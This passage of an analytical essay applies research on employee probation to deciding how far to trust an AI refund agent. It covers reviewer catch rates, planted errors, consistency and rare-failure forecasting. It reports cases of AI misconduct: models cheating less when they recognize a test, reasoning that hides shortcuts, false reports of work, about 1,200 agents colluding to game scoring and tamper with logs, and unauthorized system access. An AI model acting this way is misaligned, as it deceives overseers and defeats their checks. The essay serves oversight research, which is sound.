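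The label made no statistically significant difference across all the managers. But among the managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts, about 23% of those surveyed, the "AI employee" label reduced accuracy by about 16% compared with the "AI tool" label. The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's objections that were correct. These managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

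The result is therefore narrower than the 18% drop in errors caught that Ferrazzi and Smith cite. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes an article by some of the researchers, also gives the 18% figure without mentioning that the effect appeared only in some companies. A result from a quarter of the sample, split three ways, is weaker evidence than one from the whole sample. But it comes from the companies most likely to run a formal probation for an AI agent, so the shop should take it seriously.

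The managers who found fewer errors also asked more often for someone else to check the documents. Requesting an unnecessary review reduced their payment. Under these terms, 50% of those with the "AI tool" label requested a review, and the "AI employee" label raised that share by 22 percentage points. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles says these managers do not necessarily think the work is good but feel that checking it is no longer their job. She recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

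### Correcting for failures that nobody noticed

The earlier rule, that the shop needs about 3/p clean cases to show a failure rate below p, assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share d of them, a failure enters the log with probability p × d in each case. After n cases without a correction, the shop can be 95% confident only that:

p ≤ about 3 / (n × d)

With 3,000 cases and a catch rate of 13.6%, the limit is 3 / (3,000 × 0.136), or about 0.7%, instead of 0.1%. On 100,000 refunds a year, the shop would have to prepare for roughly 740 failures rather than 100.

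| Share of failures caught | Highest plausible failure rate after 3,000 cases without a correction | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 89% | 0.11% | 3,400 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 13.6% | 0.7% | 22,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 60,000 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.7% would make about 22 mistakes in 3,000 cases. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of mistakes would notice three of these on average, and about one time in 20 they would notice none.

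The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss every kind of failure. If they catch most arithmetic errors but never recognize a forged receipt, the shop can't learn how often the agent accepts forged receipts, no matter how many cases the reviewers approve. The shop should therefore estimate the catch rate separately for each serious kind of failure.

### Ways to keep reviewers alert

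The shop can't use the 13.6% figure for its clerks, because they review refunds, not computer commands. It can measure their catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic and Wiles did. Staff prepare decisions that are wrong in known ways and mix them with the agent's real ones, and the payment software blocks the payment if a clerk approves one. These planted cases count towards the clerks' catch rate but not towards the agent's record.

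If the clerks catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. A cautious shop would use 50%, which puts the limit after 3,000 cases without a correction at 0.2%. If they catch 12 of only 20, the range is about 36% to 81%. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a $4,000 refund for a pair of socks is much easier to spot than a plausible claim outside the return period. Clerks who know that some cases are planted have a reason to keep looking.

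Shorter sessions may help too. Suppose clerks catch 17% of failures in their first 50 cases and 5% after that, roughly as the testers did. In a session of 200 cases, they would catch 8% overall. If the shop split the same work into four sessions of 50, and attention recovered in between, they would catch 17%, so the same number of cases would provide about twice as much evidence.

Another method is blind second review, in which a second clerk decides a sample of the complaints without seeing what the agent or the first clerk decided. The second clerk's presence should not give the first a reason to relax, so the first should not know which cases are in the sample. If the first clerk finds a failures in the sample, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, the total number of failures is roughly:

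a × b / m

This works because the share of the second clerk's findings that the first also found estimates the first clerk's catch rate. Anthropic's experiment can test the formula because the true total is known. The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, the automated check caught 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives 978, but the true number was 1,053. The estimate is too low because people and software tended to miss the same commands. Two clerks with the same training may miss the same failures even more often, so the shop should treat the result as a minimum. A second review also finds few failures when failures are rare, so the shop can use it most efficiently on large or disputed refunds.

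An automated check doesn't get tired, but it can consistently miss certain kinds of errors. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If the shop builds its check on the same model version as the refund agent, both may misread a rule in the same way. The log should also include every refund that the check blocks, because otherwise an agent that attempts many improper refunds would still have a clean record.

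Adding a person to approve actions that an automated check already reviews may achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, which would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The shop's clerks would be more useful reviewing the blocked cases, the largest refunds and any proposed change to the agent's instructions.

The federal rule on signatures suits an AI agent better than an employee because a missed deadline does less harm. An employee would lose a job, but the refund agent's limit would only fall from $500 back to $50 until a manager renewed the increase. The shop can give each increase an end date, after which the old limit returns unless the agent's named owner renews the higher one. Renewal could become another request that people approve 97% of the time. To prevent this, the owner should first decide ten difficult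 cases without seeing the agent's answers, and then record the clerks' latest catch rate beside the number of corrections.

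## What a good probation predicts about people

Even if reviewers catch every mistake, a probation only shows how somebody works while on probation. An employer who confirms the person in the job is assuming that skill lasts, that good behaviour will continue, and that conduct won't change once dismissal becomes harder. Research on employees has found that skill mostly lasts, and so does a tendency to attract complaints, but attendance can drop as soon as job protection begins.

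### Early skill and later skill

Sturman, Cheramie and Cashen (2005), in *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency*, combined earlier studies of employees' performance over time and separated real changes from measurement noise. The correlation between performance in one year and performance a year later was between 0.67 and 0.85. The correlation between measurements fell as the interval grew, but it levelled off above zero.

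Measurement noise was often as large a problem as real change in performance. Reliability, or how closely two measurements of the same performance would agree, was 0.83 for subjective ratings in simple jobs but only 0.50 for objective measures in complex ones. If the lowest of these figures applied together, the correlation between one year's results and the next year's would be only about a third (0.50 × 0.67).

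The most detailed evidence comes from schools. Researchers can estimate a teacher's "value added", which is how much their pupils gain on tests compared with similar pupils elsewhere. In *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures*, Staiger and Kane used six to nine years of results for each teacher in three large school districts. A teacher's value added in a single year had a correlation of between about 0.5 and 0.8 with their average over a whole career. The correlation between one year and the next was lower, between 0.25 and 0.62, and critics cite such year-to-year figures as proof that the measure is too unstable to use.

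The second set of figures is higher because a comparison of two single years contains two errors, while a comparison with the career average contains little more than one. If each year's score is a fixed ability plus an independent error, then:

correlation with career = √(correlation between two years)

A correlation of 0.36 between years therefore implies a correlation of 0.6 with the career. Under the same assumptions, the average of two years would correlate with the career at 0.73, and the average of four years at 0.83. The formula fits the data well. In one district, math scores correlated at 0.42 between years, which implies 0.65 with the career and matches the actual figure. Likewise, a shop whose refund agent has a good month and then a bad one should look at the cumulative record before deciding that the record is useless.

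In *Do First Impressions Matter?*, Atteberry, Loeb and Wyckoff (2013) followed new elementary teachers in New York City for five years to see what a school could know about them after two. Results from the first two years explained about 26% of the variation in teachers' average math results over the next three, and 18% in English. First-year math results alone were a poor guide, explaining only 8% of the variation in the third year. But the first two years predicted far more than the teachers' credentials, test scores, university, race and gender, which together explained less than 3%.

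| Math results in the first two years | Later in the lowest 40% | Later in the highest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 62% | 21% |
| Highest fifth | 10% | 69% |

Forecasts for individual teachers were rough, with a typical error about as large as the typical difference between teachers. A cautious rule would also have overlooked weak teachers much more often than it singled out good ones. If the city had singled out the worst 5% after two years, fewer than ten of those teachers would have ended up in the top third, while about 200 of the others would have ended up in the bottom third.

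### How high to set the bar

Deciding whether to keep somebody means choosing between that person and a replacement. A school ignores this if it dismisses teachers only when it is 95% certain that they are below average. Staiger and Kane show that such a school will keep some teachers who have a 90% chance of doing worse than a succession of beginners would.

Staiger and Rockoff (2010), in *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, used figures from New York and Los Angeles to calculate how selective a school should be. In their simplest model, a school should keep a new teacher only if it expects that teacher to be better than the average of its whole staff, beginners included. If it kept anyone worse, it could raise its average by being stricter. Assuming that 40% of the variation in a year's scores reflects lasting differences between teachers, they found that the school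 should dismiss about 80% of new teachers after their first year.

The figure is so high because a weak teacher with tenure may stay for ten years or more, whereas dismissing a good one mainly means the school has another year with a beginner. Even if only 20% of the variation were lasting, the best dismissal rate would be above 70%. Schools that could postpone the decision in doubtful cases did slightly better, but schools that had to wait two years or more before dismissing anyone did worse.

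The recommendation depends on a steady supply of equally good recruits, but few people would train for a job they had an 80% chance of losing. Staiger and Rockoff reply that the gains in learning would be worth more than doubling salaries. Their calculation also leaves out the harm to dismissed teachers.

The shop should copy the comparison but not the 80% figure. It should compare the agent with the clerk who decides $400 refunds now, since clerks make mistakes too. But the case for a very high bar depends on how hard it is to remove a tenured teacher. The shop can lower its agent's limit in a minute, so a mistaken promotion does less harm, provided somebody notices the mistake before the agent does anything irreversible.

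### Officers who attract complaints

Misconduct is harder to study, because few employers publish records of it. Chicago is an exception, since a 2014 court decision opened its register of allegations against police officers. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) compared civilians' allegations with the city's later payouts in civil rights lawsuits. The 1% of officers with the worst records led to almost five times as many payouts as officers in general.

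Busy officers in violent districts attract more complaints, so Rozema and Schanzenbach adjusted for each officer's district. They found that officers who moved continued to attract allegations at about the rate their earlier record predicted. They compared allegations from 2002 to 2008 with payouts from 2009 to 2014, so that the same incident could not count in both. Among the 80% of officers with the best records, the number of allegations had no relation to later lawsuits. Complaints are therefore a sign of serious trouble only when an officer has a very large number of them.

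*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) applied machine learning to newer Chicago data. The 1% of officers with the highest predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit proven misconduct on duty within two years, but only 12% of them did. A pattern of earlier complaints was more predictive than any single serious one, and complaints that investigators had not upheld also helped predict misconduct.

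The shop should still treat one falsified log entry as strong evidence, because it can check the entry against what the agent did. A customer complaint may be false or may reflect bad luck, so it takes several to establish much. The shop should also keep complaints that staff could not confirm. Chicago upheld only 2.4% of civilians' allegations, and a department that kept only those would have discarded most of its evidence.

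Counting only confirmed cases can also make a record unfair. The Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP* summarizes a study by Stroube, who found that Black and white officers in Chicago received allegations at similar rates, but investigators were more likely to uphold allegations against Black officers.

### Why removals prevent so few complaints

If early complaints predict later ones, a police department should be able to prevent many later complaints by dismissing the officers with the most complaints at the end of probation. *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated by Incapacitating a Few "Bad Apples?"* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) tested this on officers Chicago hired between 2000 and 2007. It ranked them by complaints during the standard 18-month probation and followed them for another ten years.

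Of the 2% of officers with the most complaints about force during probation, about 18% were also in the worst 2% over the following decade, nine times as many as chance would produce. Chalfin and Kaplan simulated replacing the worst 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking. According to *Removing 'bad apples' from police forces unlikely to significantly reduce use-of-force complaints* (2021), the American Society of Criminology's summary of the published study, this would have reduced complaints about force by only 6.1% and all complaints by 4.6%.

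A calculation shows how both results can be true. Officers near the 90th percentile during probation later received 2.76 complaints each over ten years, compared with 1.67 for the median officer. Suppose a department has ten officers near the 90th percentile and 90 median officers. Together they receive about 178 complaints. If the department replaces the ten with median officers, the total falls to 167, a reduction of 6%. The reduction is small because most complaints concern the other 90 officers, even though each of the ten receives about two thirds more complaints than a median officer.

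In hindsight, dismissal seems much more effective than this. Between 2012 and 2017, 10% of Chicago's officers accounted for 70% of the complaints about force. But there were fewer than 3,000 such complaints among 11,283 officers, so most officers would have had none even if complaints had been distributed at random. When Chalfin and Kaplan assigned them at random, the top 2% of officers received 18% of the complaints, compared with 26% in reality. Some of the officers with the worst records were therefore mostly unlucky.

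A five-year probation would identify the worst officers more accurately, and replacing the worst 10% would prevent 16% of later complaints about use of force. But the public would have to put up with those officers for five years first. Chalfin and Kaplan conclude that early warning systems should aim mainly to change how all officers behave.

*Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) found that officers committed less misconduct after investigators upheld an allegation against them, and that neither desk duty nor doing less police work explained the change. If people behave better when misconduct has consequences, they may behave worse after probation ends and those consequences become less likely.

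### The week that job protection begins

A large Italian bank could freely dismiss new office staff during their first 12 weeks, after which they were protected. Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, followed 858 of them week by week for a year. Absence rose abruptly once the protection began, particularly among men. An earlier version of the paper (Ichino and Riphahn, 2001) reports that days absent per week more than doubled.

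The timing of the increase suggests that employees took more days off because they had become harder to dismiss. Absence jumped in week 13, just when the bank lost its ability to dismiss them easily. If new employees had gradually learned that colleagues take days off without getting into trouble, or had gradually cared less about impressing their managers, absence would have climbed steadily. A flu season or a holiday is also an unlikely cause, because the staff had joined at different times over two years and it would have reached them at different stages of employment. Dismissals can't explain the jump either, because removing the people who were absent most would have lowered average absence.

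The employees did not necessarily become lazy, since some may have come to work ill during probation and later stayed at home, as they should. Either way, a manager who used the first 12 weeks to forecast attendance would have been wrong.

Riphahn and Thalmaier (1999), in *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*, found a similar jump in absence among white-collar and public-sector workers when probation ended. Jacob, in a paper also called *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, studied a case where job protection was weakened. In 2004, Chicago's public schools let principals dismiss teachers with less than five years' experience for any reason, and teacher absences fell by about 10%.

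Some improvements made under pressure last after the pressure ends. Taylor (2024), in *Employee evaluation and skill investments*, studied a reform in Tennessee under which teachers had to score above a cutoff in both their fourth and fifth years to earn tenure. Their pupils' results began to improve in the second and third years, before any score counted. The improvement was still there in the sixth year, when newly tenured teachers no longer had anything to gain from their scores. Taylor attributes this to teaching skills that the teachers built in the earlier years and kept after the incentive had gone.

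A good probation predicts people's ability better than it predicts how hard they will try once their jobs are secure. A teacher who has learned to explain fractions will still know how the next year, but has to decide every morning whether to turn up.

### People who leave the data

All of these studies are limited because some people drop out of the data. Atteberry and colleagues began with 7,656 math teachers, but only 842 had results for each of their first five years. Many of the others had moved to grades or subjects without tests, and some had left teaching. If weak teachers left sooner, the remaining group looks better than the full group the city hired. Chalfin and Kaplan included only officers who still worked for the department in 2017, so anyone who had resigned or lost the job after serious misconduct is missing.

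Selection can also make a probation look less useful than it was. Suppose that scores during probation correlate with later performance at 0.6 among everyone hired, and that the employer keeps only the half with the higher scores. Among those who remain, the correlation falls to about 0.41, because the range of scores is narrower without the low scorers. An employer who studies only its permanent staff may then wrongly conclude that its probation predicts little. The bias is small where supervisors pass nearly everyone.

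Employers can rarely find out how a person they dismissed would have done. A shop can come much closer with a software agent. If it rejects a refund agent after probation, it can keep giving the agent copies of real complaints, without letting it pay refunds, and compare its decisions with those of the agent that passed. After several such trials, the shop would know whether its pass mark separates good agents from bad ones.

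### Which findings carry over to AI agents

The findings on skill apply best to AI agents. A teacher's yearly score depends on perhaps 20 children, and a dog barking outside on test day can lower it. A refund agent can decide thousands of cases in a month, so measurements of its skill should contain much less noise. People's skill also drifts over the years, while a forecast about an agent is more likely to fail because of an update, a new setup or a different kind of complaint.

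The findings on removing the worst officers apply least to AI agents, because officers differ from one another, whereas copies of one model version share their faults. Shutting down one instance that approved a forged receipt therefore achieves almost nothing, and the shop can't improve its agents by dismissing 80% of the copies. It would have to try different models or setups. Replacing the version replaces the whole workforce at once, but how much this helps depends on how much better the new version is.

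It is unclear whether the jump at the end of probation would carry over to AI agents. An instance has no job to protect and no sick days to take, but it may be able to tell that staff have stopped approving its payments, and its conduct could change then, as the employees' did in week 13. The shop can look for a jump as Ichino and Riphahn did, by comparing the agent's failure rate just before and just after the promotion. It should compare the same kind of case, such as $50 refunds for lost parcels, because a change in the cases could also raise the failure rate. It should also promote the agent in different weeks for different groups of customers, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a holiday sale for a change in conduct.

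Staff must review the sampled cases as carefully after the promotion as before it, because lighter checking might hide an increase in failures. They must also keep the agent from seeing that the review is unchanged, or it might not notice the promotion. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the shop needs about 2,300 reviewed cases from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. If it doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the shop needs about 23,500 from each.

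## What good past conduct predicts about AI agents

Forecasts about employees always involve some guesswork, because people tire, learn, and relax once their jobs are safe. The refund agent's model version and setup can stay the same. If they do, and the complaints it handles don't change either, last month's record is a good guide to its average performance next month. The record is a weaker guide to single decisions and very rare failures, and it can mislead badly if the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

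### One complaint, several answers

A language model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, but small rounding differences can still change the answer, and these can depend on how busy the servers are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents' conduct varies from run to run by testing 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. Some tasks simulate airline customer service, where the agent talks to an imaginary customer and changes bookings or issues refunds under the airline's rules. The others are research questions that require browsing the web and reading files.

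They score the consistency of an agent's results on each task and then average over all tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Suppose two refund agents are both right 90% of the time. One always gets the same 10 complaints in 100 wrong, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 10% chance of error on every complaint, so its consistency is 0.64. Their monthly failure rates look the same, but staff can learn which complaints the consistent agent gets wrong and handle those themselves. The inconsistent agent may decide a complaint correctly on Monday and wrongly refuse the same complaint on Tuesday.

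Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, including the newest. Over two years of releases, the models' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The shop should therefore rerun a complaint many times before concluding that the agent handles it well. If the agent gets it wrong 10% of the time, five runs will all come out right 59% of the time. The shop needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

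Other results are more encouraging for a shop. When the team rewrote the instructions with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals, most recent models did nearly as well on the customer service tasks, though several did much worse on the research questions. Rabanser and colleagues think the tasks differed because customer service allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does less damage. The newest models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

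The agents' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had made a mistake. After each task, the team asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On the customer service tasks, most models' ratings did not help distinguish right results from wrong ones, and only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A shop that has clerks check only the refunds its agent rates with low confidence would miss many of the errors.

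These results come from only 26 customer service tasks, because the team excluded 24 that contained errors. Another AI model judged the rule violations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, in which its actions have no outside effects. They also warn that an agent can be perfectly consistent in pursuing the wrong goal.

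### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The wording of some complaints may lead the agent to make an improper payment once in a hundred runs. If the shop runs each complaint once, it will usually see nothing wrong. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same complaints. It estimates the chance that each query produces the unwanted behavior, either by running the query many times or by reading the probabilities directly from the model, and then extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries to the risk in a much larger set.

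The extrapolation relies on a linear relationship. If p is the chance that the riskiest query in a set produces the behavior, −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −ln p by a constant factor.

Suppose the shop runs each of 1,000 complaints many times in a sandbox. The riskiest complaint leads to an improper payment in 1% of runs. The tenth riskiest does so in 0.1%, which is about what the shop should expect for the worst of 100 complaints. If p is the worst complaint's probability of an improper payment, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to about two thirds of its value, as the number of complaints rises from 100 to 1,000. Multiplying −ln p by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts for larger numbers of complaints.

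| Number of complaints | Chance that the riskiest one leads to an improper payment |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the queries instead of the riskiest ones.

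Another of their experiments is closer to the shop's situation. They wrote 100,000 different sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave each assistant multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking more power. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from how it acts at work.

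An error of a factor of ten means that the 13% in the table could be 1% or close to 100%. Such a forecast can give the shop reason to look for a dangerous kind of complaint, but it is too rough for setting a spending limit. The method also assumes that future complaints will come from the same source as the tested ones, which won't be true if fraudsters adapt. It can only extrapolate from behavior that sometimes occurs in the tests. If an agent cheats only when it sees a particular sign, a million tests without that sign won't reveal the cheating.

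### Conduct when the agent recognizes a test

At the Italian bank, absence jumped in the week when job protection began. In a small experiment from November 2026, peralice found a comparable change in an AI model (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and in 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without it and in 53% with it.

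A company that tested Fable 5.2 only in obvious tests would underestimate its cheating on this task almost fivefold. Fable 5.1 cheated more, but its test results would be a better guide to its behavior elsewhere. The result is tentative, since peralice did the work in a couple of days and changed only one sentence in one task. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Claude Opus 5.5 in a wider set of such tests (about 10% compared with about 30%), but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring.

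*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may be a real improvement. But cheating rates in tests will fall both if models become more honest and if they get better at recognizing tests, so anyone relying on these tests needs to know how much of the fall comes from each.

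AI developers are unsure how well good past conduct predicts future conduct. OpenAI reports that its models increasingly reason about how they will be graded or monitored, which it calls "metagaming". It does not consider this harmful in itself, but says that a model needs such reasoning to get around monitoring and may stop writing it down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

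The shop can repeat peralice's comparison with its own agent by running the same staged complaints with and without a line that says they are a test. About 30 runs of each version are enough to detect a difference as large as Fable 5.2's. If the agent behaves differently, its good conduct under close supervision is poor evidence of how it will behave without it. If it behaves the same, it may be equally honest in both cases, or it may have recognized the staged complaints as tests without being told.

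An agent's conduct can also change because the rules become clearer. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess in what the instructions called a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition requiring the decisions to come from the model's own thinking, Astra did not use the program in any of five games. Rerunning a case with the rule stated plainly separates ignorance from misconduct, and here it suggests that the rule was unclear, although Astra's failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse. Five games are weak evidence, however, because a model that still used the program 45% of the time would avoid it in all five about one time in 20.

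### Explanations that leave out the shortcuts

A refund agent's written reasoning often reveals things that its final decision does not, such as a skipped step in the policy, so reviewers may come to treat the reasoning as part of the record. A training error at Google shows how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

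Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause.

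If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A reviewer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen a 10% improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts overall.

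The shop doesn't train the model, but it can create similar pressure by how it chooses the agent's instructions. If it tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one under which the agent admits the fewest shortcuts, it may have picked the one that makes the agent least open. It should use payment records and orders to compare what the agent did under each set, and treat a shortcut the agent admits less severely than one that staff had to discover.

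An agent's reasoning can be uninformative even when nobody has penalized it. *Why do models task game*, an August 2026 study mainly of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models often misrepresented their work without any sign of a plan to deceive. A typical line of reasoning just before a false report was "Let me summarize what I've done." The study also compared many models and found that those that cheated more on agent tasks tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The researchers call this weak evidence of a general tendency. If the pattern holds up, the shop could learn something about an agent's honesty from questions that take almost no effort to ask.

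### 1,200 agents and one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that assesses risks from AI, and Redwood Research investigated together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. Some tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

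An agent's record of working alone may not predict what it will do in such a group. Suppose that an agent on its own starts a scheme like this once in 10,000 runs. If the shop runs 1,200 agents that cannot communicate, an average of 0.12 of them will misbehave. If they can communicate, there is an 11% chance that at least one starts a scheme. If 700 take part whenever that happens, the average number misbehaving rises to about 80, more than 600 times as many. Testing each agent alone would give the same one-in-10,000 rate in both cases.

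Not every agent joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one that judged another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part. The shop can't learn which agents would refuse by watching them work alone, because no other agent is there to involve them. If it plans to run hundreds of refund agents that share notes or messages, it should put them through probation together and treat their means of communication as part of the setup.

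noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts investigators of the incident examined were spoofed, meaning they did not show what had really happened. A log is reliable only if separate software writes it and the agents can't edit it.

The agents also persisted with their cheats for days. An agent that never gives up on a task will build an excellent record of finished work, but the same persistence can lead it to exceed its instructions. The shop's probation should therefore include cases where the right decision is to stop and ask.

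### How rare the incidents are

Most work by AI agents is uneventful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found the same four incidents and nothing else similar or worse.

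Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But three of the four were among the roughly 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first search, which covered only those in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security test. That is one in 47,000, a rate more than 2,500 times as high. The overall rate is lower mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts involved no comparable opportunity. An agent's failure rate is therefore useful only for the type of task that produced it, and a vendor can make almost any incident look rare by adding unrelated work to the total.

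The first search also missed the fourth incident, because it overlooked a group of transcripts with internet access. In the larger search, an automated filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time.

The incidents extended beyond two companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented dozens more incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate why the agents behaved as they did in the most serious ones. Investigating causes would also help a shop, because an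 unclear rule predicts different future failures than a habit of cheating does.

### Safe because of limited ability

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims or conduct at odds with what the company intends. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this conclusion for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication,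 but METR says that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

An agent that is safe only because its abilities are limited can become unsafe as models improve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent would try to do serious damage if it could, and a 2% chance that it would succeed if it tried, so the overall risk is 0.1%. If a more capable version has a 50% chance of success, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though the agent's intentions have not changed and its record is still clean.

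A clean record is also less informative for a more capable agent, because it may be better at hiding misconduct. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that the refund agent is an opportunist, and that an opportunist attempts something improper once in 1,000 cases. If reviewers catch 90% of its attempts, 3,000 cases without a detected offense lower the chance that the agent is an opportunist from 5% to about 0.35%. If it hides its attempts so well that reviewers catch only 5% of them, the same record lowers the chance only to 4.3%. This calculation excludes agents that deliberately wait for a better opportunity.

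The change may already be under way. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers wrote that as training expanded, their agents found more complex cheats that were harder to detect. In its report, Anthropic bases part of its argument on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, but concedes that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the models of July 2026, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even for the coming months. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has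 only taught models to do well on alignment tests.

A model's inability to deceive its overseers can still justify trusting it for a while, if someone measures that inability. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't deceive its overseers successfully, whatever its aims. This argument applies only to the version tested, and it no longer holds once a version passes.

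The shop can apply the same reasoning to its refund agent. The agent is able to issue an improper $50 refund, so if it has had good opportunities to do so and no sign that it was being tested, its restraint is some evidence about its tendencies. To find out whether the agent could hide such a refund from the clerks, the shop can instruct it to try, using fake customers and no real money. If the clerks catch nearly every attempt, the clean log is good evidence that the agent has behaved well, and the shop should repeat the test with each new version. If they miss most attempts, the shop should rely on the spending cap in its payment software until it has a better way to check.

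## Promotion into a different job: the Peter principle

A refund agent with a good record on $50 refunds will probably keep handling them well. But if the shop promotes it, the agent will also have to make decisions it has never made. In *The Peter Principle* (1969), Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull described what often happens to people promoted this way: "In a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence."

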